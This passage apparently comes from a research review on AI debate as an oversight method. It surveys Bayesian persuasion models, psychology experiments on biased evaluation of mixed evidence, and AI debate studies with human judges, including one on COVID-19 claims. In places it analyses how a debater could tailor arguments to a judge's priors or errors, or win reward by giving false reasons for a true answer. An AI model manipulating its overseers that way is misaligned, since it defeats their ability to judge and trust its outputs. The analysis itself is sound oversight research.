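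The debaters in this model can only cite facts. Glazer and Rubinstein note that the errors disappear if the first debater may instead claim that three specific facts are in its favour, and the second wins by disproving any one of these claims. A first debater with three favourable facts then can't be proved wrong, while one with fewer has to include a false claim. The second debater needs to prove only one fact, as in the protocols where a judge settles a single leaf question.

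### Debaters who choose what to investigate

A debater may also be able to decide which tests to run. In the standard model of this kind, by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a persuader designs a test and the listener sees the result. Suppose a debater wants the verdict "flaw", and the judge gives the flaw a 30% chance and will rule for it at 50%. The debater does best with a test that always raises an alarm if there is a flaw, and raises a false alarm as often as the judge will tolerate:

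highest tolerable false-alarm rate = prior / (1 − prior)

For this judge the false-alarm rate is 3/7, or about 43%. If 30% of such programs have a flaw, the test raises an alarm for 60% of all such programs, and the judge rules "flaw" each time, even though she knows exactly how the test works and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The same test would not persuade Ruth, who starts at 10%, because an alarm would raise her probability only to 21%. To persuade her, the debater would need a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 11%. Omar starts at 60%, so he would rule "flaw" without a test.

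An opponent can upset this plan by investigating further. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models several persuaders who choose what to investigate and then make verifiable statements about what they found. More competition tends to reveal more information. This is easy to see when two debaters want opposite verdicts. If an alarm leaves the judge at 50% and she rules "flaw", the opponent is certain to lose, so it will reveal the whole truth to gain some chance of winning. The other debater will do the same whenever the judge is unsure and leans towards "no flaw". This argument does not depend on the judge's prior, so Ruth and Omar would reach the same verdict.

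The key assumption is that each persuader can investigate anything, including exactly what a rival's test left unclear. A persuader who can run only a separate, weaker test may not be able to correct the rival's. In an experiment, Wu and Ye (2021, *Competition in Persuasion*) found some support for the effect of competition. Two competing persuaders who acted in turn revealed more in total than a single persuader did.

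### Debaters and judges with different priors

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, consider a rational persuader and a rational listener who have different priors but agree about how any test works. Under certain conditions, the persuader can gain from a well-chosen test for almost every pair of priors, even when it could gain nothing if the listener shared its prior. The main condition is that the listener's action depends only on the expected value of some quantity.

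For example, suppose a debater's reward is the judge's final probability of a flaw. If the debater and judge share a prior, the debater expects any test to leave that probability unchanged on average. But a debater who starts at 60%, as Omar does, thinks Ruth, who starts at 10%, underestimates the chance of an alarm. If the test is right 80% of the time, the debater expects it to raise her probability to 18% on average.

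Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general result about such expectations. Under certain conditions, each of two people expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own prior. The numbers for Ruth and Omar are:

| Accuracy of the test | Ruth's average final probability, as Omar expects it | Omar's average final probability, as Ruth expects it |
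|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 10% | 60% |
| 80% | 18% | 42% |
| 95% | 40% | 20% |
| 100% | 60% | 10% |

Two people with different priors would both welcome a better test, because each expects it to persuade the other. The conditions for this result hold automatically for a yes-or-no question. With more possible answers, one person's prior must lean consistently towards higher answers than the other's, and higher test results must consistently favour higher answers. *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) gives an example in which the second condition fails and one person can expect the evidence to move the other's estimate in the wrong direction.

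The two people must also agree about what the evidence means. In the regulator example, judge B expected the report to move judge A away from B's view, because only judge A trusted the regulator.

These expectations can make debaters more or less forthcoming. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (2019), an earlier version of the work, shows that when disclosure is costly, each sender may disclose less because others are also providing information. Each sender expects the others' evidence to move the receiver towards that sender's own view anyway, so it has less reason to disclose its own. The receiver can then be worse off with more senders. A word limit makes disclosure costly in a debate, since each point a debater includes takes space from another. When concealment is costly instead, the effect reverses, and each sender's disclosure encourages the others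 to disclose.

### Whether to hide the judge's beliefs from the debaters

*Persuading skeptics and reaffirming believers* (2014), an earlier version of Alonso and Câmara's paper, extends the analysis to a persuader who does not know the listener's prior. This uncertainty can make a debater more honest. Suppose the debater who wants the verdict "flaw" correctly believes that 30% of such programs have a flaw. If it knows that the judge also starts at 30%, it chooses the test with a 43% false-alarm rate and wins 60% of the time. If the judge is equally likely to be Ruth, that test wins only 30% of the time. The test with an 11% false-alarm rate would persuade either judge and win 38% of the time, so the debater chooses this more accurate test.

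However, a debater who knew nothing about the judges could not address the auxiliary belief that divides them, such as their trust in a regulator. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study firms and political campaigns that learn about each person before deciding what to show them, and find that this can benefit both the senders and the people they try to persuade. The outcome depends on how much the senders compete and whether people are wary of being profiled. A developer might therefore tell debaters what the judges think of the main sources but withhold the judges' priors on the question itself.

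### When the same fact supports different stories

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer no new facts. Everyone already knows the data, and the persuader supplies an interpretation, meaning a set of probabilities for the data under each possible answer. The listener compares it with any other interpretation she has heard and with her own default, and adopts the one that makes the data most probable given her prior. For a yes-or-no claim, this probability is:

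fit = prior × P(data if true) + (1 − prior) × P(data if false)

Suppose a program crashes during a security test. One debater argues that the test crashes 90% of flawed programs and 5% of sound ones. The other argues that the test machine was faulty and would have crashed half of all programs, flawed or not. Ruth and Omar have no interpretation of their own.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a flaw | 10% | 60% |
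| Fit of "the test catches flaws" | 13.5% | 56% |
| Fit of "the machine was faulty" | 50% | 50% |
| Interpretation adopted | The machine was faulty | The test catches flaws |
| Final probability of a flaw | 10% | 96% |

Both judges see the same crash, but the argument that persuades Ruth does not persuade Omar. Ruth thinks flaws are rare, so a crash would be surprising if the test worked well, and a faulty machine explains it better. If the test does work well, accepting that would have brought her to 67% and she would have agreed with Omar's verdict.

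A full Bayesian who thought the two interpretations equally likely beforehand would take both into account instead of choosing one. Ruth would end at 22% and Omar at 79%, so they would still give opposite verdicts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results are qualitatively the same when listeners average over interpretations.

A judge's existing view of the data limits how far a persuader can move her. Her probability cannot rise above her prior divided by the fit of her default interpretation. In one of the paper's examples, a broker wants an investor, Pat, to buy into a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good and will invest if that probability reaches 50%. His default interpretation has a fit of 35%, so the broker can raise his probability to 57% and make the sale. If Pat started at 10%, the fit would be 30%, and no interpretation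 could raise his probability above 33%.

The broker may fail if he has to give two clients the same message. Another investor, Oscar, starts at 40% and thinks the fund's past returns are uninformative. The broker could persuade either man privately, but any interpretation that Oscar will accept leaves Pat at 38% or less. If Pat had started at 25%, he would have invested without any advice, but the pitch designed for Oscar would have dissuaded him. A shared transcript similarly limits how well a debater can tailor arguments to several different judges.

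### Whether an honest opponent can undo the tailoring

When debaters can only withhold evidence, an honest opponent who has the missing evidence can present it. False interpretations are harder to correct because they can fit the data better than the truth does.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, the same fixed chance of success applies to all five companies, and an investor who knew this would give the next one a 57% chance. A persuader argues that the entrepreneur has changed and only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The record has a probability of 8.3% under this story and 1.7% under the truth, so the investor believes the story even if she has also heard the truth. If she is willing to consider any interpretation, the persuader can raise her estimate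 to 99%.

An opponent can do better by using false interpretations that also lead to the correct estimate of 57%. One of these fits the record 29 times better than the true one. An opponent willing to use them can hold the persuader to 76%. This result is uncomfortable for AI training because a debater could earn its reward by giving false reasons for a true answer.

In this model, two persuaders who want opposite conclusions cancel each other out. Each has to offer an interpretation that fits the data better than the other's, and the interpretation with the best possible fit is one under which the data were certain to occur whatever the answer. Such data carry no information about the answer, so the listener returns to her prior. Ruth would go back to 10% and Omar to 60%, so the verdict would depend only on which of them was the judge.

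This result assumes that listeners will consider any interpretation, cannot think of their own, and do not discount an interpretation because the persuader chose it after seeing the data. When listeners consider only some interpretations, competition may cancel out only part of the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that data with only one acceptable interpretation limit what a persuader can do, and that enough such data defeat any given false conclusion.

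An honest debater could therefore look for data of this kind. In the crash example, it could ask to have three programs that both judges know to be sound tested on the same machine. If none crashes, "the test catches flaws" fits all the results better than "the machine was faulty", even for Ruth, and she moves to 67%. The opponent might then claim that someone repaired the machine after the first crash, which would fit the results even better. The debaters could settle that with the repair log, or the protocol could require both to state their interpretations before the new tests.

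Stating interpretations in advance is not a complete solution, because a persuader who may offer several could prepare a different one for each possible result. The economist Aina studies such persuaders, who must state their interpretations without knowing what the listener will observe. A protocol could prevent this tailoring by allowing each debater only one interpretation.

### Unequal debaters and misread arguments

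These models generally assume that the debaters are equally able. If the rival in the first example finds the vendor's low score only half the time, a credulous judge will wrongly assume a 5 in the other half. A sceptical judge would still treat the vendor's silence as a bad sign. The weaker the opponent, the more the verdict depends on how sceptical the judge is, and judges differ in this too. One answer may also be easier to argue for, which would give the debater defending it an advantage.

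The models also assume that a judge understands each argument. Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax this by letting her choose a wrong interpretation, but she still correctly calculates how well it fits the evidence. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, model a more specific mistake, in which the listener knows how common each of two things is but ignores the connection between them. For example, a judge might know how many programs are old and how many have flaws, without realising that old ones are more likely to have flaws. A debater who knew this could admit that a program is old without making the judge think it more likely to have flaws.

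None of these models includes the jargon and logical fallacies that influenced verdicts in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues. A debater that knows which tricks work on a judge can tailor its speeches to her errors as well as to her prior. Experiments in which AI debaters learn the judge's persona can measure how much they adapt.

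## Psychology experiments on people who read the same mixed evidence

Economic and causal models describe how judges could move apart, and psychologists have spent decades testing how often people do. They give the same evidence to people with opposed opinions and record how they respond. Readers of this work often confuse biased assimilation with polarization. Studies repeatedly find biased assimilation, in which people rate evidence as stronger when it supports what they already believe. Researchers rarely find polarization, in which people's opinions move further apart, when they measure beliefs before and after people see the evidence.

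### The death penalty experiment

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one with evidence that it deters crime and one with evidence that it doesn't. They had surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chosen 48 with strong and consistent opinions, half on each side. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* because they repeated it.

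Each student first read a card with one study's result and reported how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. The student then read a longer description of the study's method, its critics' objections and the replies to them. After rating how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, the student wrote an essay explaining the ratings and again reported any change of view. The student then repeated these steps for the other study.

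Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents. The two sets of results look much alike:

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study for deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study against deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

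Each group found the study on its own side more convincing, and each said that reading both had strengthened its opinion. The numbers in the last row are the participants' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Lord and colleagues did not compare answers to the same question before and after the reading.

The 1979 students reported changes in attitude in an order that matters for debate. After reading only a study's result, both supporters and opponents said they had moved towards it. Supporters reported moving by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4 after a finding of deterrence, and by −0.7 and −0.9 respectively after the opposite finding. The two groups reported moving apart only after they had read the criticisms and replies. Supporters then said they had become more favourable, and opponents less favourable, whichever study they had just read.

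A debate consists of criticism and reply, so this result would be discouraging if it were reliable. The effect was much weaker in 2014. Participants that year already reported moving apart by about three points in each direction after reading the results alone, and the criticisms made little difference.

### Reported change and measured change

In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993), participants rated their agreement with the death penalty or affirmative action from −50 to +50, read arguments on both sides, said how far their views had changed, and then answered the original question again. The study therefore measured both the change participants reported and the change in their ratings. The researchers counted anyone above +35 or below −35 as extreme. Barber's dissertation on the same question, *Attitudinal Responses to Mixed Evidence* (2012),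 describes the method in full.

On the death penalty, people with extreme views generally said they had become more extreme, and moderates said they had become less extreme. Their before-and-after scores did not support either report. Participants with extreme views did not become more extreme, and according to Barber, only the moderates did. On affirmative action, participants did not even report polarization. Biased assimilation was substantial throughout, and people who showed more of it also reported more change.

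That correlation suggests why the reports might be wrong. Someone who has just read two studies and preferred the one on her own side may feel surer of her opinion. If a researcher then asks how much her opinion has changed, she has to reconstruct what she thought half an hour ago, and she may rely on that feeling to do it.

Before-and-after scores, however, could hide a small amount of real polarization. A participant who starts at +45 can become more extreme by only 5 points but can move 95 points in the other direction. Researchers also choose participants for their extreme first answers, some of which were unusually high or low by chance. A person who usually answers 40 but happened to answer 45 will probably score lower the second time even if she reads nothing in between. Researchers could account for both effects with a comparison group that answers the same questions after reading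 something else, but neither the 1979 experiment nor most of its successors had one.

In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao separate two changes that earlier researchers had counted together. They regard moving from a moderate position to a more extreme one as genuine polarization, and they call moving from a neutral position to a moderate one articulating a position. They found genuine polarization to be "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. The distinction is useful for debate because a judge who moves from 50% to 75% has done what she is supposed to do under the protocol.

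Kuhn and Lao also report that thinking about the topic seemed to produce the changes, with or without new evidence. Such changes are hard to explain with any Bayesian account based on the content of the studies, because people who become surer of a view just by thinking about it are not responding to the likelihood ratio of anything they read. They may, however, have remembered evidence they had been neglecting.

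Guess and Coppock list five repetitions of the experiment, from 1985 to 2012, that addressed the measurement problem. They write that none of those using before-and-after scores found polarization. Barber's own four experiments, on abortion, gun control, taxes and the environment, had less consistent results. In all four, how extreme people's opinions were at the start predicted how those opinions changed, but the pattern differed between experiments.

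### Opposed groups that moved the same way

Guess and Coppock think the main fault in the 1979 design was that it had no comparison group. In three large experiments, they randomly assigned people to see evidence for a position, evidence against it, or neutral or mixed material. They looked for what they call backlash, where a group's views move in the opposite direction to the evidence.

The first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw either no information or graphs from a fictitious article that linked strict gun laws to fewer or more gun deaths and injuries. Among people who had earlier supported stricter laws, 93% still did if they saw no information, and evidence against the laws lowered this by 8 percentage points. Among earlier opponents, the same evidence lowered support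 by an estimated 2 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. Evidence in favour of the laws raised support by 3 points or less in both groups. On a broader index of gun policies, neither kind of evidence had a clear effect.

In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the American minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, and said what it should be. The estimates below compare them with people who saw one video on each side, after adjusting for earlier opinions and other characteristics:

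| Earlier opinion | Two videos for an increase | Two videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Moderate | +$1.51 | −$0.93 |
| In favour | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |

The third experiment is the closest to the 1979 original. It involved 686 people, by the corrected count in the paper's *Errata*, and used updated versions of the original death penalty studies. Each person read two studies, which could be for deterrence, against it or inconclusive. Afterwards they rated whether the death penalty reduces crime from 1 (certain it does not) to 7 (certain it does). The regression that Guess and Coppock fitted to the answers gives these averages:

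| Studies read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Two against deterrence | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Two inconclusive | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| One for and one against | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Two for deterrence | 5.4 | 3.2 |

The middle rows show the comparison that the 1979 experiment lacked. Both groups scored about 0.3 points higher after a mixed pair than after an inconclusive pair, although the difference was statistically significant only for opponents. If mixed evidence polarized people, supporters would have scored higher and opponents lower.

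Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. In the two experiments with a follow-up, the changes were smaller ten days later but had not disappeared. Coppock had reached a similar view from 20 survey experiments in his 2016 dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, whose title describes the effects of political information.

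This is strong evidence against the idea that unwelcome evidence usually backfires, but divergent verdicts remain a concern. On average, supporters stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale in the last table, even after two studies against deterrence, while opponents stayed below it after two studies in favour. If the scores were verdicts, the typical supporter and the typical opponent would disagree in every row. The two groups moved in parallel and the gap between them stayed wide, much as the gap between Ruth and Omar did after they read a transcript in the same way.

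An average can also hide people who moved the wrong way. Suppose the same study moves 70% of a group one point towards its conclusion and the other 30% one point away. The group's average rises by 0.4, yet two members picked at random will have moved in opposite directions 42% of the time. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method can prove backlash but cannot rule it out. If some people moved the wrong way, opinions should have become more spread out, and in two experiments Guess and Coppock found no convincing sign of this. In the minimum wage experiment, however, the standard deviation of the preferred wage was $4.28 among people who watched one pair of opposed videos and $2.77 among those who watched neutral ones. Backlash could explain the difference, but the videos could also have moved everyone in the right direction by very different amounts.

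The death penalty experiment also shows why the wording of a judge's question matters. Going from two studies against deterrence to two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty itself rose by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents, presumably because many opponents object to execution whether or not it prevents murders. A researcher who had asked only about support might have concluded that opponents resist evidence, even though their belief in deterrence had changed about as much as supporters' had.

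### Ratings that follow beliefs

Biased ratings have replicated much more consistently than polarized beliefs. They appeared in the 1979 study, in the experiments by Miller and colleagues, and in the 2014 repetition, where the effect was within about half a point of the original on average.

Recent work finds the same thing with short arguments like those people post online. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, first measured people's beliefs about eight claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." (quoted by the news site PsyPost). Participants then rated arguments for the claims, some with strong evidence and some without. The ratings depended more on whether participants already believed the claim than on whether the argument gave strong evidence for it.

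FORRT's register of replications, *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role on perceived argument*, records one successful replication, from 2024, by some of the same researchers. People again preferred arguments that agreed with them, but they still noticed quality, rating good arguments above inconsistent ones and inconsistent ones above appeals to authority. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on immigration with 840 British adults. Everyone read identical texts, but people favourable to immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants did the reverse.

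Several of these claims are about what the law should be, and people may rate an argument lower because they reject the values behind it. But the effect also occurs with factual claims, as in the death penalty studies.

People who read the same mixed evidence disagree partly because they scrutinize it unevenly. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, searched harder for ways to refute them and then judged them to be weaker. Thomas Kelly defended this habit as partly reasonable.

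Biased ratings and parallel changes of belief may seem hard to reconcile, but a simple Bayesian reader shows both. Suppose any study of deterrence has an even chance of being sound or worthless. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a worthless one gets it half the time. A supporter who is 90% confident in deterrence and an opponent who is 10% confident would respond as follows:

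| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a study for deterrence is sound | 62% | 26% |
| Probability that a study against deterrence is sound | 26% | 62% |
| Belief in deterrence after only the study for it | 95% | 21% |
| Belief in deterrence after only the study against it | 79% | 5% |
| Belief in deterrence after both | 90% | 10% |

Each reader thinks the study that contradicts their view is probably worthless, since an unexpected result is more likely to come from bad research. Each still moves toward the conclusion of whichever study they read, because even a doubtful study is some evidence. Two opposite studies cancel out and leave both readers where they began. A psychologist who saw only how they rated the studies would call them biased, although nothing in their beliefs would look wrong.

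The ratings therefore can't show whether a judge is reasoning well or badly. A reader who mistakenly put the unwelcome study's chance of being sound at 2% instead of 26% would produce the same pattern of ratings.

### Experiments that compare people with Bayes' rule

To tell the two readers apart, researchers need to know how each participant should update under Bayes' rule. Several have tried to work this out by controlling participants' initial beliefs or by asking what those beliefs are.

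In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) gave participants different private information before showing them the same public evidence. The participants judged a question that depended on two hidden facts, much like whether two hidden coins show the same face. Each person received a private hint about one coin, then everyone saw the same series of public hints about the other. A private hint alone doesn't help answer the question, but it determines whether a public hint counts for or against a match. If every hint is right 70% of the time, two people with opposite private hints both start at 50% on whether the coins match. One public hint moves them to 58% and 42%, and three that agree move them to 67% and 33%.

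Opinions in the experiment did move apart in this way. Different priors could not be the cause, because the participants had seen the urns the experimenters drew the hints from, and nobody had a political reason to want the coins to match. In a control condition, the public hints covered both coins. According to the theory, these hints should eventually outweigh any private hint and end the disagreement.

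The last round tested whether people would agree once they had enough information to do so. Each participant saw every earlier choice made by the five others in the group, which was enough to work out their private hints. A sizeable minority still held to opposing answers. On average, people gave their own information more than twice the weight of the information revealed by others' choices, but they did not discount information this way when the experimenters presented it directly.

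Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute this to excessive doubt about other people's reasoning. Some doubt was justified, because about 20% of participants had favoured one answer in the first round, when they had no reason to favour either. But those same participants gave their own information more than ten times as much weight as other people's. The rest gave their own information about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the disagreement began for reasons that Bayes' rule permits, but it persisted mostly because of a minority who reasoned poorly.

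Experiments on real controversies have to measure participants' prior beliefs instead of setting them. In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) told people in Australia and the United States how strongly climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They measured participants' support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, perceived agreement among scientists, and acceptance of human-caused warming. In Australia, supporters of free markets responded to the information more than opponents did, so the two groups' views moved closer together. In the United States, strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of human-caused warming.

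The Australian result shows that a political outlook does not always make people reject unwelcome science. In Cook and Lewandowsky's model, the American result comes from active distrust of climate scientists among a small number of conservatives. Someone who expects scientists to exaggerate together can treat news that nearly all of them agree on a claim as evidence against it, as judge B did with a captured regulator's clearance. The model does not settle whether the distrust was reasonable, since people may distrust scientists because they dislike the scientists' conclusions.

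*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) tests whether people mistakenly use their priors twice when evidence is ambiguous. In the paper's model, a person first uses her prior to decide which side the evidence supports, then updates as if it had clearly supported that side. Someone who starts at 60% and reads a summary that supports neither side might count it as favourable, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and rise to 75%. A careful Bayesian would give the summary a ratio of 1 and stay at 60%. In the experiment, participants interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Their interpretations followed their priors, and over half the participants showed polarizing behaviour. This is more polarization than Guess and Coppock found, perhaps because the experiment asked for an interpretation of each summary and looked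 at individuals, while Guess and Coppock compared group averages.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) removed most of the ambiguity in *Bayesian or Biased?*. They asked Americans for their beliefs about the answers to partisan factual questions, gave them imperfect but informative signals about the truth, and asked again. Because they knew each person's initial beliefs and how reliable the signals were, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have believed afterwards. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended closer to the Bayesian answer. This gives little support to the popular theory that clever people depart further from Bayes' rule in their own side's favour because they are better at defending it.

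Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager surveyed 1,642 Americans while officials were still counting the votes in the 2020 US election (*A Belief Systems Analysis of Fraud Beliefs Following the 2020 US Election*, 2023). They asked people how likely fraud was, who would benefit from it and who would win the true vote. They then asked how people's belief in fraud would change under hypothetical outcomes. Belief in fraud rose if a person's preferred candidate lost and fell if he won.

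A Bayesian model of the three beliefs predicted the changes well, even though they look like wishful thinking. Suppose two voters both put the chance of large-scale fraud at 20%, and both think their candidate would lose 80% of the time if it occurred. One thinks the candidate would lose a fair count only 10% of the time, and the other thinks 80%. If the candidate loses, the first voter's probability of fraud should rise to 67%, while the second's should stay at 20%. A partisan change of belief is therefore not enough to show motivated reasoning. However, the first voter's probability rises entirely because of their confidence in winning a fair count, and the calculation doesn't show that this confidence is well founded.

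### Measurements that would separate the two readings

Most experiments don't measure everything needed to apply Bayes' rule, so the responses they record often fit both a biased reader and a Bayesian one. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty is 80% confident that it deters murder, reads a study that finds no effect, and stays at 80%. If she thought beforehand that this result was equally likely whether or not the death penalty deters murder, she is right to stay at 80%. If she thought the result had a 30% chance of appearing when the death penalty deters murder and a 60% chance when it does not, she should have dropped to 67%. An experimenter who records only her opinion of the death penalty cannot tell whether she updated correctly.

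Political psychologists have argued at length over whether people who respond differently to the same evidence are biased. When Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019) defended a meta-analysis that had found similar partisan bias in liberals and conservatives, they had to answer the objection, among others, that its studies measured rational Bayesian updating rather than bias.

In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm that had put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught the error. Supporters came away thinking deterrence was safer, and opponents thinking it was more dangerous. Benoît and Dubra point out that the alarm system failed but the safeguards worked, and that a person can reasonably think either fact matters more. Most participants already knew of the incident. Those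 who gave the safeguards more weight would already have supported deterrence, for the same reason that the article reassured them. The participants' written comments fit this account, with supporters dwelling on the safeguards and opponents on the breakdown.

Unlike a bias theory, Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts that believers and sceptics will not move apart after reading mixed evidence of an unfamiliar kind. Their example of such evidence, for nuclear deterrence, combines experiments in which people weigh risks well with brain research in which extreme threats provoke emotional reactions. If the two groups still moved apart after reading it, bias would be the better explanation.

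Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment found no polarization, but it is a weak test of this theory, even though the evidence was of a familiar kind. In Benoît and Dubra's numerical example, one more mixed study moves a believer from 50.1% to 53.0% and a sceptic from 47.9% to 46.2%. If we spread probabilities evenly over a seven-point scale, the larger change is less than 0.2 points, about the size of the experiment's standard errors.

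An experimenter who wanted to separate bias from Bayesian updating would need more questions, and would need to ask most of them before the participant sees the result:

| Measurement | What it would separate |
|---|---|
| The probability of each possible result if the claim is true and if it is false | A justified refusal to move from an unjustified one |
| Trust in the source, before the source reports anything | Distrust that explains the response from distrust that the result provoked |
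| A rating of the method with the result hidden, then again with it shown | Views about method from reactions to the conclusion |
| The same belief before and after, with a randomly assigned comparison group | Real changes from misremembered ones and chance variation |
| Responses to familiar and unfamiliar mixed evidence | Opinions sorted by earlier evidence from a general bias |

The timing matters because a person can adjust her likelihoods to suit her conclusion. Once she has said that a result against deterrence is twice as probable if there is no deterrent effect as if there is one, she can't reasonably decide later that such results mean nothing. The third measurement needs care because a Bayesian may also lower her opinion of a method when it gives a surprising result. Her earlier answers determine how much she should lower it, so the test is whether she lowers it more than that.

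Even all these answers would show only whether each person was consistent. Someone who says in advance that every study from a certain university is worthless, and then ignores one, has followed Bayes' rule. To find out whether her distrust is accurate, the experimenter would have to use sources with a known track record.

### From two studies to a debate

The materials in the death penalty experiments include a very short debate. In one of the texts that Guess and Coppock used, researchers compare ten pairs of neighbouring states and find that murder rates were higher in the death penalty state in eight of them. Critics object that another ten pairs might have given the opposite result. The exchange ends with the researchers replying that they have tried another ten pairs, and that seven of them gave the same result.

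A debater on the other side could have raised more objections. If the death penalty had no effect and each pair were a coin toss, eight or more of the ten would go in that direction about 5% of the time, and seven or more about 17% of the time. States may also have kept the death penalty because they already had many murders, and the whole comparison depends on this auxiliary question. In the experiments, each reader had to think of such objections alone, and Edwards and Smith's results suggest that readers think of them mainly for the study they dislike. In a debate, an opponent would also raise objections to the study they like.

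A debate also shows a judge each side's best attacks on the other, and a judge who already leans one way may accept only the attacks that suit her. The 1979 students reported something like this after reading the criticisms, though the weaker result in 2014 makes it doubtful. Guess and Coppock note that people may respond worse to a real argument with an opponent than to a dry summary of research, and they speculate that insults between the sides would make people distrust unwelcome arguments. Watching the argument without taking part may protect a judge from some of this.

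The participants' task also differed from a debate judge's. They were reading invented studies for an experimenter who had no stake in the answer, so they had little reason to wonder what evidence had been left out, whereas a debate judge knows that each side chose its evidence to win. Participants could also report any opinion on a scale, often about a policy rather than a fact, while a judge must pick one of two answers. In the death penalty studies, there was no correct answer to score participants against. The small parallel shifts that Guess and Coppock measured would count as successful persuasion in a survey, but most would leave a verdict unchanged.

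Studies of AI debate could easily use the same random assignment. A researcher could randomly assign judges with opposed opinions on a factual question to read transcripts in which the stronger evidence favours one answer or the other. If a transcript moves both groups' probabilities in the same direction, the debate is conveying information to both, and the share of judges who change their verdict shows how often that information is enough to overcome a judge's initial opinion.

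## AI debates judged by people with opposed beliefs

Two research teams have run AI debates with human judges whose beliefs they measured beforehand. One team recruited people who disagreed about COVID-19. The other asked judges about little-known technologies and grouped them by whether their initial assumption was true or false. In both studies, judges became more accurate after debates, but neither team reported how often judges with opposed beliefs agreed.

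Earlier experiments mostly avoided questions on which judges had opinions. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues then found that longer debates helped judges answer questions about stories they had not read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that human judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy, and that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The judges in these last two studies lacked information that the debaters had and had little reason to favour either answer beforehand. The debaters only had to inform them, whereas debaters facing a judge with a strong prior also have to change her mind.

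### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness.

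Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could question either debater in each round, and gave a second answer and confidence at the end. In consultancy sessions, a single consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. The debaters and consultants could cite web pages, some accurate and some misleading, but the judges saw only what the AI systems told them about those pages.

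The team collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions:

| | Debate, mainstream | Debate, sceptical | Consultancy, mainstream | Consultancy, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 64.2% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Correct after | 71.1% | 69.0% | 55.9% | 64.3% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 8.6% | 10.6% | 22.9% | 14.9% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15.5% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 19.9% |

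Rahman and colleagues report some of the rates in the last two rows. The others can be calculated from their accuracy figures and the share of judges who changed their answers.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. Mainstream judges ended 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges 4.7 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups differed mainly in how they responded to consultants, so these results don't show that debate helps mainstream judges more. When the consultant was wrong, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with it in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also slower to trust an AI adviser.

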